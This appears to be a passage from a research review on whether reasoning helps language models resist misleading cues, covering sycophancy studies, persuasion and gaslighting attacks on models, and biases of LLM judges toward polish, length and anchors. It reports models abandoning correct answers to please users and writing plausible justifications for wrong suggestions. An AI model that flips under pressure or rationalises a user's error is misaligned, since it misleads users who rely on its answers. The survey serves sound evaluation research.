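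The limit often failed to control the amount of thinking. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 437, 575 and 620 tokens at the three positive limits. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at each, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest. Kraishan therefore analysed the tokens each model used, and found no reliable fall in bias for any model as token use rose. For Claude, the estimated change was +0.003 per doubling of tokens, with a standard error of about the same size. A fall of more than about 0.03 across Claude's whole range of token use is therefore unlikely, while average bias scores in the other model families were between 0.24 and 0.30. Telling the models to restate every number before answering lowered the pull of arbitrary numbers by 0.015, from an average of about 0.16, but this could be chance.

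*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) shows the same gap between requested and actual reasoning. Claude Opus 5 produced visible thinking in none of its 720 forced choices at low effort, none of 720 at medium effort, and 24 of 720 at high effort. It kept choosing the same position in at most one of 18 dilemmas at each setting, so there was also little position bias for reasoning to remove.

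Two other studies found that more reasoning effort helped. In *BiasTrace* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B gave fewer biased answers to questions about social groups at medium effort than at low. But its reasoning at low effort averaged 24 tokens and was often missing entirely, so the study comes closer to comparing some reasoning with none. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that higher effort reduced the influence of a model's own values in two tasks. It also explains that comparing long and short reasoning at one effort setting can mislead, because a first estimate that conflicts with the model's values may lead it both to reason longer and to show less bias. Changing the effort setting avoids this problem.

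Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, found that the benefit of higher reasoning effort in actual judging depends on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human pass-or-fail decisions on 84% of 200 proofs at both its default and high reasoning settings, though the high setting cost four times as much. GPT-OSS-120B's agreement improved considerably with more effort. Grayzel added no superficial cues, so the study did not test whether more reasoning makes judges harder to sway.

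A developer could instead spend the extra computation on repeated verdicts. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, explain why this stops helping. If p is the chance that a judge ranks a wrong solution above a right one, then

p = p² + p(1 − p),

where the first term is systematic error and the second is inconsistency between runs. Averaging many scores makes the ranking more stable, but a judge that usually ranks a pair wrongly will then do so almost every time. In their tests, two models ranked their own solutions to mathematics, coding and puzzle problems. Inconsistency kept falling with more computation, while systematic error fell at first and then levelled off. A cue that usually pulls a judge towards the worse answer would cause the kind of error that averaging can't remove.

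None of these budget studies gave a judge padded answers or expert labels while varying how long it reasoned. The closest evidence, from Kraishan's decision tasks, gives no reason to expect that a bigger budget would make a judge less swayed by such cues.

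## Does reasoning protect a model from a wrong suggestion when it answers a question?

Reasoning should protect a model from a cue better when it answers questions than when it judges, because many questions have an answer the model can work out, while judging often comes down to preference. Here the cue is a wrong answer suggested by a user, an expert or a persuasive passage. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with the user against the evidence *sycophancy*.

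Rejecting every suggestion would be no better. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore counts harmful flips, which follow an objection with no new information, separately from helpful flips, which follow relevant evidence. Most of the experiments below measure something close to the harmful flips alone, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score.

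### Checking a suggestion or arguing for it

Suppose a jacket costs $80 after a 20% discount. A user asks for the original price and adds that a mathematics professor thinks it was $96. A model that reasons can ignore the hint and work out that $80 is 80% of the original price, so the original price was $80 / 0.8 = $100. It can also test the hint by taking 20% off $96, which gives $76.80 instead of $80.

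But the model can also reason its way to the professor's figure. It takes 20% of $80, which is $16, and adds that to $80 to get $96. Both calculations are correct, and the mistake of taking 20% of the wrong price is easy to miss.

This second possibility has been a concern since at least 2023, when Turpin, Michael and colleagues published *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Later studies cite the paper as evidence that a model can switch from its own answer to one the user suggests, and that it can write a rigorous-sounding justification for the user's mistake.

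A model may also build a case for an answer that it favoured from the start. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied this in Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B. They recorded the probability P that a model gave each of the n options before it reasoned, and measured how undecided it was by

H = −(1 / log n) Σ P log P,

which is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when the options are level. They analysed Mistral on common-sense questions most closely. When it was more decided, its reasoning was shorter, said less about why the other options were wrong, and more often supported its first answer.

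These are correlations, and easy questions may need less reasoning. Wan and colleagues found stronger evidence by replacing OLMo2's reasoning with reasoning from Mistral that supported a different answer. OLMo2 followed Mistral's reasoning in 78% of cases when it leaned only weakly toward its own answer, and in 50% when it leaned strongly.

That study didn't test outside suggestions, but its result suggests that the timing of a suggestion may matter. Mammen and colleagues found that a physician's endorsement can change a model's immediate answer. If a hint shifts the model's leaning before it starts to reason, its reasoning may then support the hinted answer. A strong initial leaning towards the right answer could also protect the model from a wrong hint.

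### The same hint with and without step-by-step reasoning

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares having models answer directly, without explanation, with having them reason step by step first. The test used about 3,000 questions with known answers, covering mathematics, exam subjects and common misconceptions. Some prompts added "I think the answer might be" and a wrong answer, while others attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor. The table shows how often, in percent, the models adopted the wrong suggestion on questions they had answered correctly without it.

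| Model | User's hint, direct | User's hint, step by step | Professor's hint, direct | Professor's hint, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9 | 14.5 | 50.4 | 23.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1 | 23.9 | 77.3 | 44.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5 | 25.1 | 50.7 | 18.4 |
| o3-mini | 5.5 | 1.3 | 21.8 | 11.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.3 | 8.2 | 83.9 | 20.7 |

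Reasoning helped five of the six models, some of them greatly. Qwen abandoned 84% of its right answers under the professor's hint when it answered directly and 21% when it reasoned. But Claude abandoned about nine percentage points more with reasoning under either hint, so the paper's claim that reasoning reduces sycophancy "across all settings" is too strong. OpenAI's o3-mini is a reasoning model and presumably reasoned in both conditions, so its figures are weak evidence of the effect of switching reasoning on.

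The direct and step-by-step columns may not cover the same questions. If Feng and colleagues collected hint-free answers separately for each condition, reasoning would have added harder questions to the "correct" group, and a model is probably easier to sway on those. The table would then understate the benefit of reasoning for the five models that improved. This difference in questions is unlikely to explain Claude's result, because with reasoning Claude also adopted the hint more often on questions it had originally got wrong (45% against 25% for the user's hint).

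Some of the protection may start before the model writes anything. Feng's team used the internal activations of the three open models to estimate how strongly each model favoured its original answer over the suggested one. The instruction to reason shifted this balance towards the original answer before the first word of output. However, a model told to reason doesn't normally begin with an answer letter, so the instruction may only have weakened its preference for any letter at that point.

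When reasoning failed on these questions, the written steps often supported a different answer, or none, before the conclusion abruptly switched to the suggestion. Less often, the models made calculation errors or invented facts that favoured the suggestion. So the second route to $96 does happen, but for most of these models reasoning prevented more harmful flips than it caused.

### Trained thinking against arguments and false background

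Models whose thinking can be turned on or off allow a similar comparison for trained reasoning. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had models try to persuade one another to change correct answers to multiple-choice exam questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Hunyuan-7B each received the arguments with thinking on and off. Thinking lowered the share of wrong answers they adopted by an average of 3.4 percentage points. When the persuading model also sent the text of its own thinking, the reduction was 10.4 points. Telling ordinary models to think step by step also helped, but less.

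Another experiment seems to show the opposite. In *Thinking in a Crowd*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave 6,828 multiple-choice science and language questions to Qwen3-8B and Hunyuan-7B, along with short passages written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some passages were correct and some contradicted the lesson behind the question. The figures are accuracy in percent.

| Passages in the prompt | Qwen, thinking off | Qwen, thinking on | Hunyuan, thinking off | Hunyuan, thinking on |
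|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 96.2 | 70.1 | 83.1 |
| First false passage | 76.2 | 79.9 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| Second false passage | 74.3 | 77.3 | 63.5 | 68.6 |
| Both false passages | 74.9 | 77.0 | 63.6 | 62.5 |
| One correct, one false | 85.8 | 93.0 | 74.4 | 83.3 |

The paper concludes that thinking amplifies the damage from misinformation, and it does when each mode is compared with its own starting accuracy. With both false passages, Qwen's accuracy fell 19.2 points with thinking on and 11.5 with it off. But the thinking mode started much higher and was still more accurate in five of the six tests with only false passages. For a developer who wants the most right answers from Qwen, thinking on is the better choice in every condition in the table.

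These losses are also net figures. Some wrong answers may have become right, so the number of right answers that became wrong is at least as large as the loss. With both false passages, at least 20% of Qwen's right answers became wrong with thinking on, and at least 13% with it off.

The false passages worked differently from a hint, because they could mislead a model that reasoned well, without any pressure to agree with someone. In one example, the model has to identify the figure of speech that describes a restaurant nobody visits any more because it's too crowded. The answer is a paradox, but a false passage defines a paradox as an exaggeration. A model that carefully applies this definition will reject the right answer, and nothing in the passage indicates that the definition is unreliable.

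Thinking did help when the model could check the false passage against a correct one. With thinking on, adding a correct passage to the first false one raised accuracy by 13 points for Qwen and 12 for Hunyuan, compared with 10 and 5 with thinking off. Adding an irrelevant passage instead raised Qwen's accuracy by only 4 points with thinking on, so most of its gain came from the correct content.

### Does the model have to be able to solve the problem?

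To check a hint, a model needs some way to reach the answer without it. In Wan's tests, reasoning raised accuracy on algebra questions by 13 to 28 points across the three models, while its effect on common-sense questions ranged from a 2-point loss to a 14-point gain. This fits DeepSeek-R1's results with authority cues, where its advantage over its non-reasoning counterpart came entirely from mathematics and chemistry.

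The figures from Feng's team don't clearly support its further claim that reasoning protects right answers better than wrong ones. The five models that reasoning helped provide ten comparisons, one for each model and type of hint. In seven of them, reasoning reduced adoption of the hint by more percentage points when the model's original answer was wrong than when it was right. As a proportion of the starting rate, the reduction was larger for wrong answers in five comparisons and for right answers in the other five. Models did adopt hints more readily when their original answer was wrong, in all but one of the 24 combinations of model, hint and prompt.

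General reasoning ability doesn't guarantee protection either. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight models on probability problems, with reasoning on and off. Its 20 counterintuitive problems lead people and models toward a plausible wrong answer. Reasoning made most models more accurate on these problems, but it didn't clearly protect them when the prompt included a wrong suggestion. Models with high accuracy were only slightly more resistant than the rest. In two of the three tests, the wrong suggestion was the intuitive answer, so it may have reinforced a mistake the model was already inclined to make.

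When a question has no checkable answer, a model has less to reason from. Feng's team and *Reasoning or Rambling?* both found that models changed position more often on moral dilemmas or debatable claims than on factual questions. But moving towards a user's view on a dilemma or debatable claim isn't necessarily a mistake, so these changes can't count as harmful flips.

### A suggestion before or after the model's own answer

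In Feng's experiment, the model received the hint with the question. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) compared this with giving the hint after the model had answered, when its reasoning was still visible in the conversation. They asked five reasoning models about images of clocks, pathology slides, mathematical figures and social situations, and kept only the questions each model got right without pressure. The table shows how often the models switched to the user's wrong answer, averaged over five ways of suggesting it.

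| Model | Suggestion with the question | Suggestion after the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43.4% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.0% | 23.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6% | 54.5% |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.9% | 10.8% |

Grok was much harder to sway when it had already reasoned to the right answer. Claude and Gemini seem to have been easier to sway, and it made little difference to the other two models. As in the reveal test with summaries, the second message may itself have affected the answers, because it asked the model to reconsider. All five models reasoned in both conditions, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done without reasoning.

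Islam and colleagues also took cases where a model had given in to pressure and replaced its reasoning with what it had written without pressure. This corrected 79.2% of the wrong answers on the mathematics questions, which suggests that the answer depends on the preceding reasoning. But the restored reasoning probably contained or implied the right answer, so the model may have copied the conclusion without following the steps.

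Reasoning models differ in how well they keep to a correct answer when they are challenged repeatedly. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked models 700 multiple-choice questions and challenged every correct answer eight times. The challenges included "Are you sure?", a wrong alternative, an expert's disagreement and a claim that most people disagreed. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, averaged 91.3% accuracy over the eight rounds. Seven of the nine reasoning models averaged 95% to 99%, but the other two averaged less than GPT-4o, with DeepSeek-R1 at 89.9% and Claude 4.5 at 86.3%.

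By the paper's counts, GPT-OSS-120B abandoned 5% of its initially right answers at least once, compared with 6% for GPT-5.1, 40% for DeepSeek-R1 and 52% for Claude 4.5. Most of these models did better than GPT-4o, but they are all different models, so training other than reasoning training could explain why.

Li and colleagues note that several models were more accurate after the challenges than on the original questions. They suggest that the models used the extra rounds to correct errors, but that can't be right, because the study challenged only answers that were already correct.

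Results on image questions were worse. In *Benchmarking Gaslighting Negation Attacks Against Reasoning Models*, Zhu et al. (2025) found that o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost an average of 26 to 29 points of accuracy after a user denied their answers.

### Bare claims and arguments

A suggestion with reasons gives the model steps to check, but also an argument to repeat. Avena's team compared three kinds of wrong suggestion. A wrong number alone lowered accuracy by an average of 11% of its starting value. The same number with a fallacious argument written by the researchers lowered it by 7%, and a wrong solution produced by another model lowered it by 34%.

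For a model with the average accuracy of 0.59 on the 20 counterintuitive problems, those losses amount to about 1.3, 0.8 and 4 problems. The first two are too close to tell apart, but the third is much larger. The third version could also change which wrong answer the prompt suggested, so its effect may not come entirely from a better argument. Avena and colleagues could separate the effect of the answer from that of the argument by giving the other model's wrong answer without its solution.

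The quality of an argument may matter less than its length. In one comparison in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, models adopted the wrong answer 46.3% of the time when they saw only the persuader's message and 65.8% when they also saw its thinking. Adding meaningless padding of the same length instead raised the rate to 62.3%, and repeating the conclusion raised it to 70.9%. Content also mattered, because adding another model's thinking about the same question lowered the rate to 32.4%. Some of that thinking may have contradicted the message by supporting a different answer.

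In Islam's tests, simply stating the wrong answer alongside the question swayed the five models in 58% of cases on average. The average was 45% for a claim of authority and 24% when the user expressed confidence in the wrong answer. A model may treat a flat statement as information and "I'm certain" as one person's opinion, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

Li's team likewise describes a concrete wrong suggestion as effective against every model and an expert's disagreement as the least effective challenge overall. The expert never named an alternative answer, so the two challenges differed in more than the claim of expertise. The paper's breakdown also casts doubt on whether the wrong suggestion was effective against every model. Of the 155 failures attributed to it, 44 came from Grok 4.1. The remaining 111 are slightly fewer than the average of 127 for each of the eight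 challenges.

Sustained persuasion seems to mislead models far more often than short challenges do. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o kept its correct answer in only 27.3% of cases after three rounds of misleading appeals, and the first round had the most effect. The same model's accuracy averaged 91.3% over Li's eight one-line challenges. The two experiments used different questions, so the gap can't all be due to the arguments. Neither experiment compared GPT-4o with and without a reasoning prompt.

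## Which features does a rubric lead a judge to over-reward?

A judge grading an essay or a summary often has no answer to work out, so developers give it a rubric that tells it what to look for. The rubric then affects which features earn points, and polish can earn more than it should in four ways:

- A criterion names the surface feature. Fluency and clarity are qualities of the writing, so better writing should raise those scores.
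- The judge takes the feature as evidence of something else, such as a confident tone for accuracy or length for completeness.
- A high score on one criterion pulls up the scores on the others.
- The weights let points for polish make up for an error.

To see how these features combine, suppose a judge scores two answers from 0 to 5 on four criteria. One is plain and correct, and the other is polished but contains an error.

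| Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | Conciseness | Fluency | Equal weights | Accuracy 0.7, others 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Polished, with an error | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| The same, if polish inflates accuracy | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.25 | 4.1 |

With equal weights the answers tie at 4.0, because the faulty answer's two-point lead in fluency cancels the plain answer's two-point lead in accuracy. If the polish leads the judge to give the faulty answer 4 for accuracy, it wins by 4.25 to 4.0. With 0.7 of the weight on accuracy, the plain answer wins by 4.6 to 4.1 despite that inflated score.

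A smaller weight would also have been enough. If accuracy has weight a and the other criteria share the rest equally, the plain answer's lead over the inflated score is

a − 2(1 − a)/3 = (5a − 2)/3,

which is positive when a is above 0.4. If the good impression also adds a point each to completeness and conciseness, accuracy needs a weight above 4/7, or about 0.57. But if the judge misses the error and gives both answers 5 for accuracy, the polished answer wins at any weight below 1. Weights protect accuracy only as far as the accuracy score still reflects the error.

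### Predictable text scores well on criteria that don't mention it

*Perplexity* measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. If the model gave the i-th of N tokens the probability pᵢ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ),

so a text in which every token had a one-in-five chance would have a perplexity of 5. Conventional, fluent prose tends to have low perplexity.

*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) compares GPT-4's ratings of news summaries with those of human experts. The table shows the average perplexity of the summaries GPT-4 rated 2 out of 5 and of those it rated 5, with the same averages for the experts' ratings.

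| Criterion | GPT-4, rated 2 | GPT-4, rated 5 | Experts, rated 2 | Experts, rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 7.45 | 6.01 | 7.71 | 6.39 |
| Factual consistency | 7.61 | 6.06 | 7.42 | 6.43 |
| Relevance | 7.53 | 5.51 | 7.14 | 6.26 |
| Coherence | 8.15 | 5.34 | 6.80 | 6.36 |

GPT-4 and the experts favoured predictable text about equally when grading fluency. GPT-4 favoured it more than the experts did on the other three criteria, above all on coherence, where the gap between low-rated and high-rated summaries was 2.8 for GPT-4 and 0.4 for the experts. The judge also gives credit for predictable text when it is supposed to be grading something else, so naming fluency as a criterion doesn't seem to be the main problem here.

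These averages depend on how many summaries fall into each group. If a judge rarely awards a 5, its 5s will go to extreme cases, which would widen the gap. It is harder to explain in this way why the source articles behind the summaries GPT-4 rated 5 for coherence were also more predictable than those behind its 2s (6.5 against 8.3). For the experts, the two figures were almost equal. Easier articles may lead to better summaries, but the experts' ratings show no sign of this.

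*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports the same tendency in pairwise comparisons. Most of the open models in the study preferred the more predictable answer, whether or not they had written it, and did so more strongly than people did.

A more detailed rubric might direct the judge back to what each criterion means. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2024), using eight datasets with 34 criteria in total. In one prompt, they asked only about the quality of the response. In another they named a criterion, such as coherence, and in a third they also defined it and described each score. The table shows how well the judges' scores correlated with human ratings.

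| Judge | Quality only | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

The two GPT models gained from having the criterion named, but the detailed descriptions added almost nothing. With the full rubric, Llama 3 8B and Mistral gained 0.05 or more, while Phi-3 lost most of what it had gained from the name. GPT-4 Turbo seems either to score "coherence" the same way whatever definition it is given, or to already use a definition that matches the rubric's.

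Murugadoss's team also scored responses without prompts, using an open model's perplexity on each response. On criteria about textual quality, perplexity correlated at 0.51 with human ratings, compared with 0.44 for prompted scores. It also beat the full rubric on three of the eight datasets, though on a set of conversations it reached only 0.19, compared with the rubric's 0.43. So people reward predictable text too, and a judge that does the same may be scoring as intended. As with formatting, agreement with people can't show how a judge behaves when a response's polish doesn't match its accuracy.

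### Doubt counts as error, and length as completeness

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests the link between tone and accuracy directly. The judge saw a question, a reference answer and a response, and decided whether the response was correct. GPT-4o had added phrases of confidence, such as "I am confident that", or of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", to the responses, and human annotators checked the results. The table gives the percentage of right verdicts on GPT-4's 844 correct and 156 wrong responses.

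| Judge and responses | No phrase | Confidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, correct responses | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, wrong responses | 46.8 | 61.6 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, correct responses | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3 70B, wrong responses | 67.9 | 73.7 | 76.2 |

Llama 3 8B rejected more than half of the correct responses once they expressed doubt, even though it was given the reference answer. It also rejected more of the wrong ones. Across the 1,000 responses, doubt changed about 399 verdicts for the worse and 64 for the better. The 70B model's verdicts changed much less.

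Both judges accepted correct responses most often when they were stated plainly, and slightly less often when they claimed certainty. The experiment therefore only partly supports the idea that judges mistake confidence for accuracy, because the judges treated doubt as a sign of error but did not reward claims of certainty.

Some of the added phrases change more than the tone. One response begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a strict grader might take as declining to answer. But human judges ignored the phrases and went by correctness. The other model judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and all five models showed some bias against expressed doubt in at least part of the tests. In pairwise comparisons, adding doubt to a stronger model's answers switched more than 30% of preferences to a weaker model's answers. In *Style over Substance?*, 2026 models gave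 lower scores to heavily hedged research papers, which suggests that newer judges still have this bias.

The most striking figures on length come from *Style Outweighs Substance* by Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024). They altered all the answers of one highly rated 8-billion-parameter model in one way at a time. GPT-4o-mini then judged the altered answers against GPT-4's on Arena-Hard-Auto, a 500-question benchmark whose standard procedure has the judge write its own answer and reason step by step before deciding.

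| Change to every answer | Fall in the model's score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

Shortening the answers lowered the score almost five times as much as falsifying a fact, even though the rewriting instructions were to keep every factual claim. But sarcasm and shortening affect every sentence, whereas the false fact may take up only one line of a long answer that is otherwise right. The judge also may not have known that the fact was false. A fairer test would falsify an increasing number of facts to find how many errors lower the score as much as shortening does.

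A conciseness criterion should counteract a preference for length, but only if the judge detects that an answer is too long. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash assess 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, with a separate call for each criterion. It identified 70% of the overly brief responses but only 14% of the verbose ones. This may explain why padding could help an answer with Tapwal and colleagues' small judges even though their list of criteria included conciseness. However, the result comes from a single judge and a small dataset whose original labels were also synthetic.

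Some of the conversations were factually wrong but naturally written. Gemini got 87% of all accuracy verdicts right, but that figure pools the easy conversations with the conflicting ones, so it doesn't show how often good writing led Gemini to miss an error.

### Does a good score on one criterion raise the next?

The halo effect may be stronger when a judge writes all its scores in one output, because the earlier scores are in its context when it produces the later ones.

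When Stureborg's team asked GPT-4 for four scores in a single output, its scores for coherence and factual consistency correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human experts. A summary can read well and still misreport its source, so a correlation that close to 1 suggests GPT-4 was giving nearly the same score twice. The human figure may be too low as a benchmark, however, because the experts gave most summaries 4 or 5 for consistency, and a correlation tends to be low when one of the scores hardly varies.

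The team also moved coherence to different places in the list. GPT-3.5 Turbo's coherence scores had a correlation of 0.400 with expert scores when coherence came first, and 0.391, 0.359 and 0.368 when it came second, third and fourth. The correlation was slightly lower in the later positions, as one would expect if earlier scores distort later ones. The effect is small, and it comes from a different model than the 0.979 figure.

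Good work tends to be good in several respects, so even a perfect judge's scores on different criteria would be correlated. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to remove the effect of this shared quality. Twelve judges scored 977 Brazilian essays on five competencies, and a statistical model predicted each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. The residual is the difference between the actual and predicted scores. If a judge's residuals still rise and fall together across competencies, the judge has probably let one impression affect several scores. The average correlation between residuals ranged from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

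Whether model judges show a stronger halo effect than human graders depends on the comparison. In Sunkavalli's planned test, which used different essays for people and models, the models appeared to show a stronger effect on average. When he then compared both on the same essays with one statistical model, people showed the stronger effect.

| Essay set | Judges, range | Judges, median | Two trained human raters |
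|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| ASAP set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

He regards the question as open because he added this check after seeing the first result. The human values also depend heavily on the calculation. The same raters scored between 0.00 and 0.26 when he fitted the model to people alone. Still, nothing here suggests that language models are especially prone to halo, and the near-perfect correlation Stureborg found in 2023 models is a poor guide to these judges.

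Six of the cheaper judges then scored each competency in a separate call. Their median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, so scoring the competencies in one output probably causes some of the halo. The remaining half can't come from one written score influencing the next. A judge that treats fluent prose as a sign of good argument will do so even when it scores each criterion separately.

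#### Longer lists and leftover scores

A judge's verdict on one checklist item can also change when it assesses other items at the same time. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), judges assessed the same response one item at a time and then with up to ten items together. On medical conversations with yes-or-no items, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of items. Every verdict matched in 36% of conversations, which is roughly what to expect if each of eight or nine items has an 11% chance of changing. Repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time, so randomness explains little of the difference.

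The smaller Llama-3.1-8B matched on 73.3% of items. These agreement rates don't show which way the verdicts changed, so they establish that items interfere with one another but not that a good mark on one raises the rest. The verdict from a separate call also isn't necessarily right.

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) warns that each added criterion creates more opportunities for interference. For example, four criteria form six pairs, and ten form 45. The checklist results don't test this cleanly because the number of criteria wasn't the only difference between datasets. Qwen3-32B's agreement was lower on a dataset with only three criteria (70.1%), but that dataset used a five-point scale, which leaves more room for small changes than yes-or-no answers do.

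A score from an earlier round can affect a judge too. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave its attempt number and a random earlier score, always below the acceptance threshold of 4.0. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores than without this information. Scores fell by an average of 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, and Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points.

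Kapetanovic and colleagues describe this as a shift towards the earlier score. But in the cases they examined closely, a very low earlier score had much the same effect as one just below the threshold, so the models may have reacted to being told the text had failed before rather than to the score itself. The test also gave no scores for individual criteria, so it is only indirect evidence about whether a rubric's scores affect one another. The team tried step-by-step reasoning with only one combination of model and scoring task, and it didn't reduce the drop there.

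### The order and labels of the scale

The layout of a rubric can change the scores a judge gives. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested five judges with rubrics that listed the score descriptions from 5 down to 1 or in random order, and with rubrics that used letters or Roman numerals instead of 1 to 5. The table gives the rank correlation between the judges' scores and human scores on FLASK, a set of 2,001 responses.

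| Judge | Usual format | 5 down to 1 | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.553 | 0.575 | 0.559 | 0.556 | 0.554 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.532 | 0.535 | 0.512 | 0.539 | 0.526 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.504 | 0.489 | 0.478 | 0.487 | 0.461 |

GPT-4o hardly changed, and its largest change was an improvement. Qwen3-8B did worse in every altered format, and on a smaller set of 320 responses its correlation with GPT-4.1's scores fell from 0.66 to 0.51 when the order was random. The paper calls such biases substantial even in the most advanced models, which is too strong for GPT-4o's results. However, the correlations would not change if a judge raised every score by the same amount.

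Adding an example answer with a score had a stronger effect. When the example had a score between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give other answers a similar score. But an example scored 2 was also a worse answer than one scored 5, so the judge was given a different standard as well as a different number. Showing the same example with different scores would separate the two effects.

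Rewording a rubric can also change how lenient judges are relative to one another. Sunkavalli rewrote his rubrics without changing their meaning and ranked the judges from lenient to severe under each version. The two rankings agreed closely in Portuguese (rank correlation 0.89) but only moderately in English (0.56). None of these effects favours polished answers in particular, but because of them, a developer who changes both the criteria and the layout can't tell which one changed the scores.

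### Chosen weights and the weights a judge applies

Most rubrics let strength in one area make up for weakness in another. ResearcherBench, a public test of AI research assistants, gives core findings a weight of 3 and nice-to-have points a weight of 1, so three nice-to-have points count as much as one core finding. *Autorubric* adds up the weights of the criteria an answer meets, subtracts any penalties, divides by the total positive weight, and keeps the result between 0 and 1.

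Suppose such a rubric gives 3 points for covering the main facts, 2 for clarity and 1 for a friendly tone, and deducts 1 for a factual error. A polished answer that meets every criterion but contains an error scores (6 − 1)/6, or 0.83. A correct answer that covers the main facts but is unclear and unfriendly scores 3/6, or 0.50. The correct answer would score higher only if the penalty were more than 3 points.

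Leaving a criterion out of a rubric gives it no weight. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes this as a consequence of any explicit list, because a judge told what to consider is free to ignore everything else. For instance, a rubric for summaries that lists only clarity, structure and tone gives the judge no reason to check the facts.

If the rubric sets no weights, or the judge gives its overall verdict separately, the judge determines how much each criterion counts. Feuer and colleagues asked judges for an overall preference and a preference on each of five unranked criteria. They measured how closely each criterion's scores followed the overall scores across the models being compared. These are the averages for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

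| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer's team concludes that judges give most weight to style and completeness. The low correlation for conciseness does suggest that it counted for little. But correlations don't measure weight, and the one for style could be almost perfect even if style had no influence on the verdict. "Style" is vague, so a judge may choose an answer on other grounds and then favor it on style too. The compared models also ranged from OPT-125M, a very small and weak model, to versions of GPT, and when two models are that far apart, the same one will do better on most criteria. The tests with altered answers are better evidence because the researchers changed one feature and observed the result.

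*Schematic adherence* is a measure of how well a judge's criterion scores account for its own verdicts. Researchers fit the overall verdict o to the criterion scores f₁ to f_k,

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + β_k f_k + ε,

and also fit a version with squares and products of the scores. The better of the two fits gives R², the share of the variation in verdicts that the scores explain. According to *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), which draws on earlier measurements, R² ranged from 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B.

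Even the best weighting of the DeepSeek judge's own scores left 90% of the variation in its verdicts unexplained. The judge is a reasoning model, so trained reasoning didn't tie its verdicts to its criteria. The paper attributes the unexplained part to factors outside the rubric, but random variation in the verdicts would also lower R². These figures are for individual verdicts, while Feuer's near-perfect correlation is for averages for whole models, in which much of that variation disappears.

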